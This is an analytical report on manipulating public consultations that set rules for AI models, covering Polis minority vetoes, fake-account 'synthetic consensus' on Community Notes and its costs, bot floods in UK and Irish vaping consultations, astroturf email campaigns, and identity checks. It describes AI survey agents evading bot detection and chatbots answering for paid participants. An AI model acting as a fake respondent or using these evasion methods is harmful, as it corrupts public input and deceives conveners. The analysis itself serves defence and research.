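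Becoming a separate group doesn't give the bloc an equivalent power to get statements accepted. The bloc's agreement rate can't exceed one, so multiplying a statement's score by that rate can't raise the score.

Small and colleagues designed the score to protect against the tyranny of the majority and to respect minority dissent. It ignores group size, so a group of seven counts as much as a group of 700. If disabled users form a group and reject a rule that everyone else finds convenient, the rule fails, as the designers intended. But any cohesive minority gets the same veto, whatever its reasons. Polis analyses only votes, so it can't distinguish a threatened minority from a trade lobby, and any rule strong enough to protect the minority will also serve the lobby.

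It is unclear how large a bloc must be to get its own group. Its members would need to differ from other voters along the two directions that the map preserves, and voting oddly on one statement won't achieve that. Most conversations end with only two groups, which suggests that small factions seldom break away. When one does, a convener who looks at the group sizes will notice, but one who only reads the statements from highest score to lowest may not.

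### Estimated ratings on Remesh

Polis uses filled-in averages to draw its map but counts only real votes in its agreement rates, whereas the percentages published from Remesh include estimated ratings. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) says that Remesh's main model combines a language model with a latent factor model, a type of model used to recommend films. A latent factor model gives each participant and each answer a position on one or more unnamed scales. It adjusts these positions until they reproduce the ratings people gave, then uses them to predict the missing ratings. Somebody who agreed with several cautious answers will probably get a high predicted rating for another cautious answer.

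This saves participants a lot of work. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that a constant number of votes per person is likely to be enough to approximate the whole table, however large the crowd. But the proportion of real ratings shrinks as the crowd grows. If each participant sees 40 answers, a session with 1,000 people has real ratings for about 4 per cent of the table.

Nobody has a good way to calculate a margin of error for percentages that include inferred votes, and Goldberg and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which used Remesh data to compare ways of selecting opinions, repeated its tests on another dataset in which every vote was real because of this issue.

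To find answers that several groups support, Konya and colleagues ranked each answer by its lowest agreement rate in any demographic group. In one session on vaccine information with 273 people, two answers each had 55 per cent support overall. The first was that the AI should give all available information and refer people to the US Centers for Disease Control. Its support fell to 46 per cent among younger participants. The second was that the AI should say that there was a debate and set out the arguments. It had at least 51 per cent support in every age, religion and gender group shown, so on those figures it ranks higher.

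As part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, the team tested the process on three sets of guidelines for AI assistants, covering medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each trial used recruited American panels with more than 1,500 people in total. GPT-4 turned the best-supported answers into draft clauses, and the facilitators typically chose 7 to 15 of the 30 or 40 drafts. After experts and the public revised the guidelines, 75 to 81 per cent of the final panels supported them, with at least 70 per cent support in every demographic group.

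Ranking by the lowest rate avoids one weakness of the Polis score, because five groups at 90 per cent still produce a result of 90 per cent, but it keeps the veto. In the worked example, seven objectors in B would reduce the result from 90 to 80 per cent. They would also find it easier to get into B than in Polis, which assigns people to groups according to their votes, because participants in a Remesh dialogue state their demographic details when they join. In an open session, members of a bloc could claim to belong to whichever group was smallest.

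A consultation may also be designed to give each group a veto. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe an exercise on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal numbers from the three sides (Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza) but wanted each to have equal power over the result, since a joint statement that one side rejected would have been useless.

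They worried that a wrong prediction for one small demographic group could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. They therefore made a second list with the algorithm behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, and kept statements that appeared on either list. A language model condensed these into final statements, and every participant voted on all of them. The published statements had at least 84 per cent agreement on every side. Nobody has to trust the estimates because of this final vote, though a bloc that had joined the exercise could have voted in that round too.

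### Faking agreement on Community Notes

Researchers have studied attacks on the Community Notes algorithm in much more detail than attacks on any consultation platform. Contributors to Community Notes write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To judge this, it fits a latent factor model to the ratings:

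rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates viewpoints as numbers from past ratings, and in practice they mostly reflect political orientation. When only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support and the helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain that support. A note needs a score above 0.40.

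The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint from its ratings, and Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Gaming Consensus*. Somebody who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories, so that they appear to belong to people across the political spectrum. If all the accounts later support the same note, the algorithm registers agreement between people with opposing views, even though one person controls every account. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. In their simulation with real X data, 100 invented accounts each rated 100 notes and ended up spread across a wide range of viewpoints.

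They then calculated how many additional ratings would lift recent notes over the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores, 10.7 per cent needed fewer than ten if the added accounts had viewpoints as extreme as any seen among real users, and 7.0 per cent did if the accounts stayed within the narrower range that the simulated accounts had reached. At most 1 per cent of the lowest-scoring quarter needed so few, and none of the notes that had scored low enough to count as unhelpful did. As in the Polis example, it takes few ratings or votes to move something that is already near the threshold.

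A "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The software in effect draws a line through the ratings, with viewpoint along the bottom, and takes the height of the line at the political centre as the score. If all the raters so far are on the left and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone even further left tilts the line upwards towards the centre, which raises the score. The Polis formula does not have this flaw while the groups stay fixed, because an agreement always raises a group's agreement rate and a disagreement always lowers it.

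Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50. This covers ten accounts, at about $3 a month each for a phone plan, and ten ratings, at 5 cents each for labour. Their model also includes the cost of predicting how the algorithm will place notes, which is close to nothing. Because accounts make up almost all of the total, forcing an attacker to hold more of them would raise the cost far more than making each rating slower or more annoying to cast.

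X asks contributors to rate particular notes through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. Its new safeguard recalculates a note's score using only these requested ratings, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. An attacker can no longer succeed just by sending ten accounts to a chosen note, because X must also have asked those accounts to rate it. If X sampled 1 per cent of contributors, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000.

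X already had other defences. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and it rechecks scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. Both make it riskier to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the spectrum, but this does little against synthetic consensus, which by design includes raters on both sides.

The 10.7 per cent figure therefore describes the core algorithm, not the full system on X. It also depends on nobody reacting, whereas a note that becomes visible attracts new ratings and can stop being shown. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well and have an interest in showing that X has dealt with the problem. The vulnerability they report is more convincing than the claim that X has dealt with it, because reporting it embarrasses their employer.

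### When honest raters are biased and others are hostile

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful, which can't be known from real data. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern that matched activity on X.

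The algorithm performed poorly even when every rater was honest. It generally failed to publish around 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes, and over 80 per cent when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. The two tests differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that missing ratings make the algorithm much less accurate. Missing votes are normal in consultations too.

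Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, even without coordination, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The algorithm's filter removes raters whose judgements match the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time, and it worked well against small numbers of hostile raters. Past 12 per cent, the hostile raters had shifted the outcomes so far that their judgements no longer looked unusual.

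A minority could veto notes in this system too, although its mathematics is quite different. Coordinated raters who targeted notes from only one political side had to make up about 20 per cent of the population to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. With polarised raters, or raters who chose notes according to political side, as few as 5 per cent could suppress nine tenths of the helpful notes they targeted.

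These percentages look much larger than the ten ratings in *Gaming Consensus* because the simulation measures the takeover of a whole system, and lifting one note is easier. Somebody who wants to distort an AI consultation may only care about one or two rules, so the single-note case is often the more relevant comparison.

### How far this applies to Polis and Remesh

Polis and Community Notes both infer people's positions from how they vote, and neither can detect someone who is imitating an opponent. The idea of synthetic consensus therefore also applies to Polis, although the percentages do not. The imitation may even be easier on Polis. A fake moderate on X needs a fairly precise position on a scale, while a bloc on Polis only has to be placed in the right group, usually one of two. But Polis groups can shift as new votes arrive, and the group a bloc has joined may merge with another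 within days.

The main obstacle to coordinated voting on Polis is that the software chooses which statement a participant sees next. On X, contributors can go straight to the note they want to affect, though X's new safeguard is meant to limit this. How much protection the Polis method gives depends on the length of the list of statements. In the open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied, the median participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements. If every statement were equally likely to appear, a bloc whose members each voted on that share would need about 47 people to get seven votes on its target. But Polis sets no limit on voting, so seven people who went through the whole list would be enough. In conversations with short lists, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements anyway.

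A bloc can also gain influence elsewhere by voting on more statements than other participants do. Goldberg and colleagues warn that when participants can vote as often as they like, differences in how much each group votes can bias the totals. Someone who votes on every statement is counted in every result, while a typical participant in a long conversation is counted in about one in seven.

The short length of a consultation mostly helps the attacker. The median conversation in Gelauff's data lasted 11 days, and most participants came once, for about four minutes. X can look for accounts that act together on many notes over months or years, but a convener has only one short conversation to examine, and honest people who share a view will also vote alike in it. On X, a bad note that gets through can lose its status when more people see it. A Polis consultation gets no more votes after it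 closes, so only the convener's own analysis can correct the result.

Small consultations are the most vulnerable to coordinated voting. The median conversation had 332 participants. Nobody has shown that the 5 to 20 per cent range from Truong and colleagues' simulations applies to Polis, but if it does, a bloc of 17 to 66 people could dominate a conversation of that size.

Remesh is mathematically closer to Community Notes because its estimates also rely on a latent factor model, but its sessions are harder to target. In the live session of 300 people described earlier, a member of a bloc would have at most about a 13 per cent chance of seeing any particular answer. Altering the estimates indirectly, by voting on other answers, would be more promising. How far that could move a result is unknown.

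No published study appears to have attacked Polis directly, and published work on Remesh has concentrated on how well the method finds agreement among good-faith participants. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but this was part of cleaning the data and is weak evidence of how common manipulation is.

The closest experiments concern a different system for deliberative polling, in which participants write arguments and link them to one another. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) modelled coalitions of up to 25 per cent of participants. Coalition members all had verified identities and voted sincerely, but chose their links strategically. In *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), the obvious attack, linking one's own argument to a popular one to benefit from its support, had no effect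 on the measured outcome. A less intuitive attack did severe damage, but a single line in the system's specification was enough to stop it.

That result is a reason to distrust guesses about Polis, including calculations that assume the groups stay fixed. The software is open-source, and timestamped votes from many past conversations can be downloaded. Researchers could instead add a simulated bloc of voters to those records and rerun Polis's analysis. The replay would be approximate, because the records don't show when moderators accepted or removed each statement.

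## Fake participants and identity checks

In the worked example, seven votes were enough to block a popular statement. In an open Polis conversation, one person can cast all seven votes. The difficulty of doing so depends on settings the convener chooses before the conversation opens.

### What a second vote costs on Polis

By default, Polis lets people vote without logging in but prompts them to log in through Facebook or Twitter when they want to write a statement, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*. The organisation keeps voting this easy because it wants as few gaps as possible in the table of votes. A convener can also let people write without logging in. Polis connects returning participants to their earlier votes with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who comes back on a new phone or in an incognito window doesn't have that cookie there,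 so Polis counts them as a new participant. The organisation acknowledges that an anonymous participant could vote an unlimited number of times this way.

Creating a second identity takes only the minute or so needed to cast the seven required votes. One person could add 50 participants by hand in an hour, and a simple program could add far more. Fake accounts on X, by contrast, need a phone plan, which Selvam and colleagues priced at about $3 a month.

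If the convener requires a login for voting too, the attacker needs a social media account for every fake participant. The Computational Democracy Project expects this to limit the number of fakes somewhat, since Twitter allows only one account per email address. But one person can have many email addresses. Some of this guidance also dates from July 2020, before Twitter became X.

Polis also has stricter options. A convener that already knows its participants can give each one an identifier, called an xid, which links their votes to details such as age and gender in the convener's own database. To restrict participation to an email list but keep votes anonymous, a convener can send links that work only once. The Computational Democracy Project's older notes describe one-time access tokens as an unofficial feature that somebody has to switch on. A convener who sets up a conversation in a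 hurry will probably use the cookie instead.

### The UK vaping consultation

The best documented case of mass fake participation is a UK consultation on smoking and vaping. From 12 October to 6 December 2023, the Department of Health and Social Care used an online form to consult the public on its plans, which included restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses. Officials excluded 90,835 (76.5 per cent) as fraudulent and analysed the other 27,921, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

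Officials spotted the fakes because their data did not fit the route people take when they fill in the form by hand. The department has not disclosed its exact methods, but a program that sends answers straight to the server might, for example, skip a page that every human visitor must go through. Many of the responses were also duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

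In October 2026, the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based on the department's reports and a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes the case in detail. The form had 27 boxes for written comments, all of which were blank in the excluded responses. All but two answered only three questions. Of those 90,833 responses, over 99.9 per cent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number gave social media as where the respondent had heard of the consultation.

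Counting fake responses would have reversed the result. Among valid respondents who answered the question, 79.6 per cent agreed that disposable vapes should be restricted, 18 per cent disagreed and 2.4 per cent did not know. Maani and Gilmore calculate that 81.3 per cent would have appeared to disagree if the department had treated every response as genuine.

Press reports differ on some of these numbers. The 79.6 per cent supported restrictions of some kind. A separate question asked whether these should take the form of a ban on sale and supply, and 69 per cent supported a ban. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) gives 77 per cent as the share of responses that the department classified as fake, which is slightly too high and easy to confuse with the level of support.

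Bowthorpe also attributes the responses to AI, as does IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, which mentions "heavily duplicated wording". But responses that consisted only of ticked boxes had no wording of their own to duplicate. The University of Bath's press release, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), refers only to bots and automated responses, and according to Bot Mutiny the study does not state what technology generated them. A short script could have ticked the boxes. Anyone using a language model could easily have filled in some of the comment boxes too, making the responses look more genuine. Nothing in the evidence points to AI, although it doesn't rule AI out.

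Nobody has identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, but they could not attribute it to any company or establish its purpose.

They could not verify the department's classification either. Officials first refused to release all the responses, citing cost, then released the answers but withheld the technical and demographic data under exemptions in the freedom of information law. A large error seems unlikely, because 90,000 real people would hardly all have abandoned the same long form after three questions. Even so, keeping detection methods secret from attackers also protects a convener from scrutiny. A less scrupulous convener could discard unwelcome answers as fraudulent, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

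A department spokesperson told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case", while Maani told the newspaper that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". The controls did work, but the attacker was careless. Supporters of restrictions outnumbered opponents by at most about 17,200, assuming all 27,921 valid respondents answered that question. That many fake responses from opponents would have produced a tie, and the attacker sent more than five times as many. Spread over eight weeks, 17,200 responses would have been about 300 a day, compared with 500 genuine ones. If a program had sent them from many different connections and followed the form's normal route, they would have shown none of the signs that officials described.

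### When no fraud appears in the records

Ireland's health department wanted only residents of Ireland to respond to its consultation on vaping, but a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry publicised the consultation abroad. The department said it could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had not collected identifying information, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). When a convener collects no such information, its failure to find fraud is not evidence that the responses were genuine.

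The only available base rate for Polis has the same weakness. Gelauff excluded two conversations out of 271 (0.7 per cent), but estimating the true rate of fraud from that figure requires knowing what share of fraud such a check detects. Two conversations were affected if it detects every case, while the best guess is about 20, or 7 per cent, if it detects one case in ten, and nobody knows which is closer.

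The collection is also not a random sample, because Gelauff searched the internet for mentions of Polis conversations and downloaded the data that conveners had made public. A convener who suspected fraud might well have kept the data private. The published votes are anonymous, so a researcher can look for odd voting patterns but has no names to check, and a fake participant who voted slowly and plausibly would look like a real one.

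Most of these conversations were probably also less tempting targets than a consultation that changes the behaviour of a widely used AI model. A low rate of fraud in discussions of local policy would be weak evidence of how much fraud to expect when large companies have money at stake.

### Language models as survey respondents

A fake participant on Polis only has to click, so an attacker doesn't need a language model. Recruited panels are harder to enter and often ask for written answers. OpenAI, for example, asked participants to explain their rankings. Until recently, a coherent explanation was fairly good evidence that a person had written it, but language models can now write one too.

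The political scientist Westwood (2025) argues in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that this assumption no longer holds. Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own and gives answers as coherent and plausible as a person's. It evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood suggested that researchers may need to rely less on unverified online surveys and return to methods such as face-to-face interviews.

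Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the case and conflate different risks. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, so they released it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in defending online panels. Still, building an agent that can pass as a respondent does not show how many such agents are taking surveys.

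The evidence on that second question is more reassuring, though uneven. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found that the share of responses written with a language model's help ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. No participant used an agent that operates a browser by itself. The choice of supplier evidently matters a great deal, although 250 people is a small sample when spread over several platforms and conditions.

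Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in one pilot study on the platform, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some people copy text for innocent reasons, such as translating a question, so the share who used a chatbot was probably lower. Because an identity check establishes who owns the account and not who writes the answers, it would not have stopped those who did.

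Real participants may paste in a chatbot's answers. Unlike with Sybil accounts, the panel still has one entry per person, but the answers may reflect the model's views instead of the participant's. In a consultation on AI rules, a company could end up consulting its own model about how that model should behave. This can happen without an attacker, since paid participants who want to finish quickly have a reason to use a chatbot.

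It is harder for an attacker to push a particular rule in a recruited panel than in an open consultation. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 members and invites 1,000 of them at random. To expect seven fake participants among those invited, the attacker would need about 700 accounts in the supplier's pool before the consultation began. The attacker could earn money in the meantime by using those accounts to answer other surveys. If the supplier instead gives places to whoever responds first, an attacker with software that constantly checks for new studies could get fake participants in with far fewer accounts.

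*Public opinion trends in American society* similarly distinguishes samples that people can choose to join from those in which researchers identify each participant beforehand. An AI agent can sign up for the first kind, but in the second it can only help someone the researchers have already selected. Face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the problem. Many commercial panels are of the first kind because people sign up for the pool, even if the supplier then selects a sample that matches the census.

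Anthropic recruited its panel through PureSpectrum, so the evidence about Prolific may not apply to that panel. Paid sessions on Remesh raise the same uncertainty, because protection against fake participants depends on how the supplier checks the people it recruits. Most research platforms require only minimal proof that a participant is human, according to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*. A company that publishes consultation results could easily also publish its supplier's checks and the number of people who failed them.

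### Timing, duplicates and puzzles

Checking for suspicious timing and repeated answers takes the convener little effort, requires nothing from participants, and works well against crude attacks. *Attack of the bots* describes an online health survey of men who have sex with men, which received 13 responses in about six months. Then someone posted the link on social media, and more than 500 responses arrived in one hour. Many contained contradictions, and 24 had the same written answer to a question about how dating apps made respondents feel.

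Genuine participants also arrive in bursts, however. The largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection, held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, received 26 per cent of its responses in the first 24 hours. A convener who blocks sudden surges may shut out genuine participants on the day a newspaper covers the consultation. Several people voting from one IP address may be using the same office or library connection.

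Duplicate votes are even harder to interpret. If 85 per cent of people agree with each of seven statements, and their views on each statement are independent, about a third of them will agree with all seven (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32). Short lists of widely supported statements therefore produce many identical voting records without any fraud. A longer list makes an exact match more suspicious, but participants then tend to vote on different statements, which leaves fewer votes to compare.

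Written answers used to expose fake participants more reliably. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* reports that a survey about a fire in California showed the usual signs of bots, such as floods of responses and improbably fast completion, but the bots' answers to open questions made sense. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) used responses to three real surveys to test software that tries to recognise machine-written text. The software easily caught people who pasted in a model's answer, but it did little better than guessing when an AI agent took on the persona of a whole respondent.

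Wang and colleagues did better by combining several signs from a respondent's behaviour over the whole survey. This improved the average detection score by 0.14 over the best existing software, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking many signs at once helps because someone can instruct an agent to avoid any single one. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, because pasted text arrives all at once. These methods suit OpenAI's written explanations much better than Polis votes, which involve no typing and give software little behaviour to analyse.

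Conveners can also set tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. Maani and Gilmore note that CAPTCHAs (puzzles such as picking out traffic lights) and limits on submissions from one IP address may make interference harder, but do not change the incentive to interfere. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) raises the possibility that agents pass attention checks by exploiting clues in the structure of a web page, without working out the question as a person would. If so, even a well-designed question could fail because of how the page was built.

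Some tasks still distinguish people from AI agents fairly well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17 per cent of 240 AI-agent runs. Almost none of the respondents connected from the kind of server that agents typically use. This is good evidence that ordinary agents were rare among them, although the server check would not have detected an agent running on a home computer.

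A check that stops 83 per cent of agents can still let through many fake responses if enough are submitted. Suppose the fake responses to the UK consultation had come from such agents, and a video check with those pass rates had been the only defence. About 27,400 genuine responses and 15,400 fakes would have got through. If everyone had answered the question, support for restrictions would have been about 51 per cent instead of 79.6. The check would also have turned away about 560 real people, and a video task probably excludes blind people and those with slow connections more often than others.

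### Phones, identity documents and invitations

Checking phone numbers makes every additional participant cost money, whether a person or a program controls it, so the check doesn't depend on recognising a machine. At $3 a month for each phone plan, a thousand fake participants would cost $3,000 a month. This would deter a prankster, but a company whose product depends on an AI rule could easily afford it, and seven fakes would cost only $21. A phone check also keeps out people who share a phone or don't want to give their number to an AI company.

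Government identity documents are much harder to obtain in bulk. If a convener accepts each document only once, a person generally gets one vote. But some people have no suitable documents, and others, such as migrants with an uncertain legal status, may be afraid to show them. The convener or its contractor also has to handle sensitive records securely. For a consultation across many countries, like OpenAI's in 2025, the convener would have to recognise many kinds of documents, some much easier to forge or buy than others.

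Losing anonymity can also change the answers of people who still take part. Consultations on AI rules cover sexual content, politics and conspiracy theories, and participants may vote more cautiously if they think someone can connect their votes to their passport. The health survey that the bots flooded needed protection badly, but many of the men it was meant to reach might not have answered under their own names.

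Polis can separate the identity check from the vote to some extent. If the convener uses external IDs (xids), it can find out how each person voted. If it uses single-use links instead, it can admit only people on its list without seeing their identities in the results, but participants have to trust it not to record who received which link. Even without a login, participants may not be anonymous, because The Computational Democracy Project says it cannot rule out that its database already identifies them from an earlier conversation.

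Single-use links stop repeat voting and keep out anyone without an invitation, and the convener only has to send a few emails. They work only if the convener, which controls the invitation list, keeps fake participants off it. If anyone can join the list with a new email address, an attacker can collect as many links as they like. If the list comes from a membership register or a survey company, fakes are harder to create, but people who aren't on it cannot take part. Recipients can also forward or sell their links.

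### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials are meant to keep out fake participants, as identity documents do, while letting people stay anonymous. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, then gives them a cryptographic key. When the holder joins a consultation, software on their device proves that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is the same each time that person joins that consultation but different everywhere else. If someone tries to join twice, the convener sees the same code and rejects the second attempt. The convener never learns the person's name and cannot match the code with one from another website.

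This would close the loophole that Polis's cookie leaves open, because an incognito window or a new phone would produce the same code. But the approach depends heavily on the issuer. A dishonest or careless issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the convener couldn't tell these from genuine ones. If the convener accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare their records, one person could vote three times. Accepting only one issuer prevents this but excludes anyone that issuer doesn't serve. People without documents could again be shut out, this time by the issuer.

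A credential doesn't prove who is using it. Holders could rent theirs out, as people already do with other accounts, or let a language model vote for them. Renting real people's credentials would still cost an attacker more than opening incognito windows, and each person involved could expose the scheme.

Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that any measure against bots also puts obstacles in the way of genuine participants. A convener can reduce this conflict by leaving the consultation open, making identity checks optional, and publishing the results with and without unverified participants. X makes a similar comparison when it recalculates a note's score from the ratings it requested. If the two results agree, the convener can be more confident in both. If they differ widely on some statements, the convener can investigate those statements before turning them into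 rules. The difference would not prove fraud, because people who avoid identity checks may hold different views.

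## Organised campaigns and random selection

A personhood credential shows that a participant is one real person, but not why that person took part or who stayed away. People choose whether to respond to an open consultation, and those who care most about the outcome are the most likely to do so. An organiser can skew the responses further by finding these people, telling them about the consultation and drafting their answers.

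Suppose a million people live in a region, and 10 per cent of them oppose a rule that everyone else mildly supports. A campaign gets 2 per cent of the opponents to take part in a consultation, while only one supporter in a thousand responds. The consultation then receives responses from 2,000 opponents and 900 supporters, so 69 per cent of participants oppose a rule that 90 per cent of the public supports. Everyone who took part is real, responded once and gave an honest opinion. Higher turnout would not help by itself, because the result would still be 69 per cent if both response rates doubled. Polis's group-aware consensus score ignores the size of opinion groups, so the extra opponents would count for less under that score, though they could still block consensus, as a minority group can.

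The people with the most at stake are often the easiest to organise. When a rule would cost a few companies a great deal and benefit millions of people slightly, each company has a reason to hire a consultant, but few individuals have a reason to spend an evening reading the proposal. For example, if an AI developer consulted the public on limiting romantic role-play, companies that sell companion chatbots would notice at once, while most other people would never hear of it.

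### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The financial saving comes to about $55 a year for each resident, which is unlikely to bring many people to a public meeting, but the rules threatened the main business of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), the region's gas utility.

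A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, hired the advocacy company CiviClick to organise opposition. Both describe the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink wanted "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had reached more than half a million people from its database of advocates and generated more than 20,000 messages. The agency amended the rules halfway through, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick therefore ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. The board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

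On these figures, the number of messages equalled about 0.12 per cent of the district's population. At most 4 per cent of the people CiviClick reached sent one, and fewer if some wrote in both rounds. The board could see the 20,000 emails but not the 480,000 or more people who had not responded.

It is also unclear how many of the named senders knew about the emails sent in their names. The agency's staff contacted 172 of them, and only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. Press accounts of this check differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reports that at least three people denied writing, while CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) refers to "several individuals". Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California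 Air Resources Board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that most respondents had denied it. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* puts the number contacted at roughly 175.

All of these descriptions fit the evidence, which is only five replies, three of them denials. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who had not written could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was probably not random, because someone who had never written might reply in alarm or might delete the agency's message as spam. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

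Staff also found that several messages sent from a single CiviClick address appeared to be from different people, and that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Neither proves forgery, since a platform may send messages from one address for people who have agreed to it, and the thank-you could be a template error. But the agency had no way to tell whether the people named had agreed.

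Clevinger suggested to the Los Angeles Times that the three people might have forgotten. He also denied that AI had written the letters, though he said other campaigns were using the company's AI tools. He declined to explain how CiviClick had found people and produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. Klink said the agency had done a poor job of telling residents what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick had made it easy for them to respond. He did not say who paid. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, Sempra. This connection is a good reason to ask whether the gas industry paid for the campaign, but it does not show that the industry did.

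### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The agency's spokeswoman would not comment on whether they had. Klink said CiviClick's work made the ultimate difference, but in an article that advertised the company. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a modest influence could have mattered.

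The board was also under plenty of other pressure. A coalition that included SoCalGas had already weakened and delayed the rules, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. As Takemura reports, the utility and its allies also encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. More than 200 people signed up to speak at the six-hour meeting, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). In a statement from the Orange County Board of Supervisors, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), directors of the air board credited the defeat to more than 250 people who had spoken out against the rules. One board member, Janet Nguyen, cited the cost of appliances as a reason for voting no.

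CiviClick may not have been the only bulk sender. An anonymous online database of the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, also lists the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies. Nobody can separate the effect of the CiviClick emails from everything else, and an investigation into who wrote them would not show what effect they had.

A similar dispute arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email air regulators. Ten people named as senders said they had not written the emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the oil company gave the group $150,000 and that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules.

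### Template responses on AI and copyright

A UK consultation on AI and copyright attracted a much more open campaign. The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and invited responses from "anyone with an interest", according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*. It concerned the law on training AI models with books, music and pictures. The government set out four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, give developers a broad exception to copyright, or, as it preferred, give them an exception that creators could opt out of.

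The International Publishers Association's *UK creative industries campaign ahead of AI consultation deadline* describes several campaigns that creative industries ran before the deadline. In *UK Govt consultation on AI and Copyright*, a thread on a writers' forum, a member pointed others to practical help from the campaigns: guidance from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society and a template response. The form had about 50 questions, so a novelist without a lawyer might well have needed the template.

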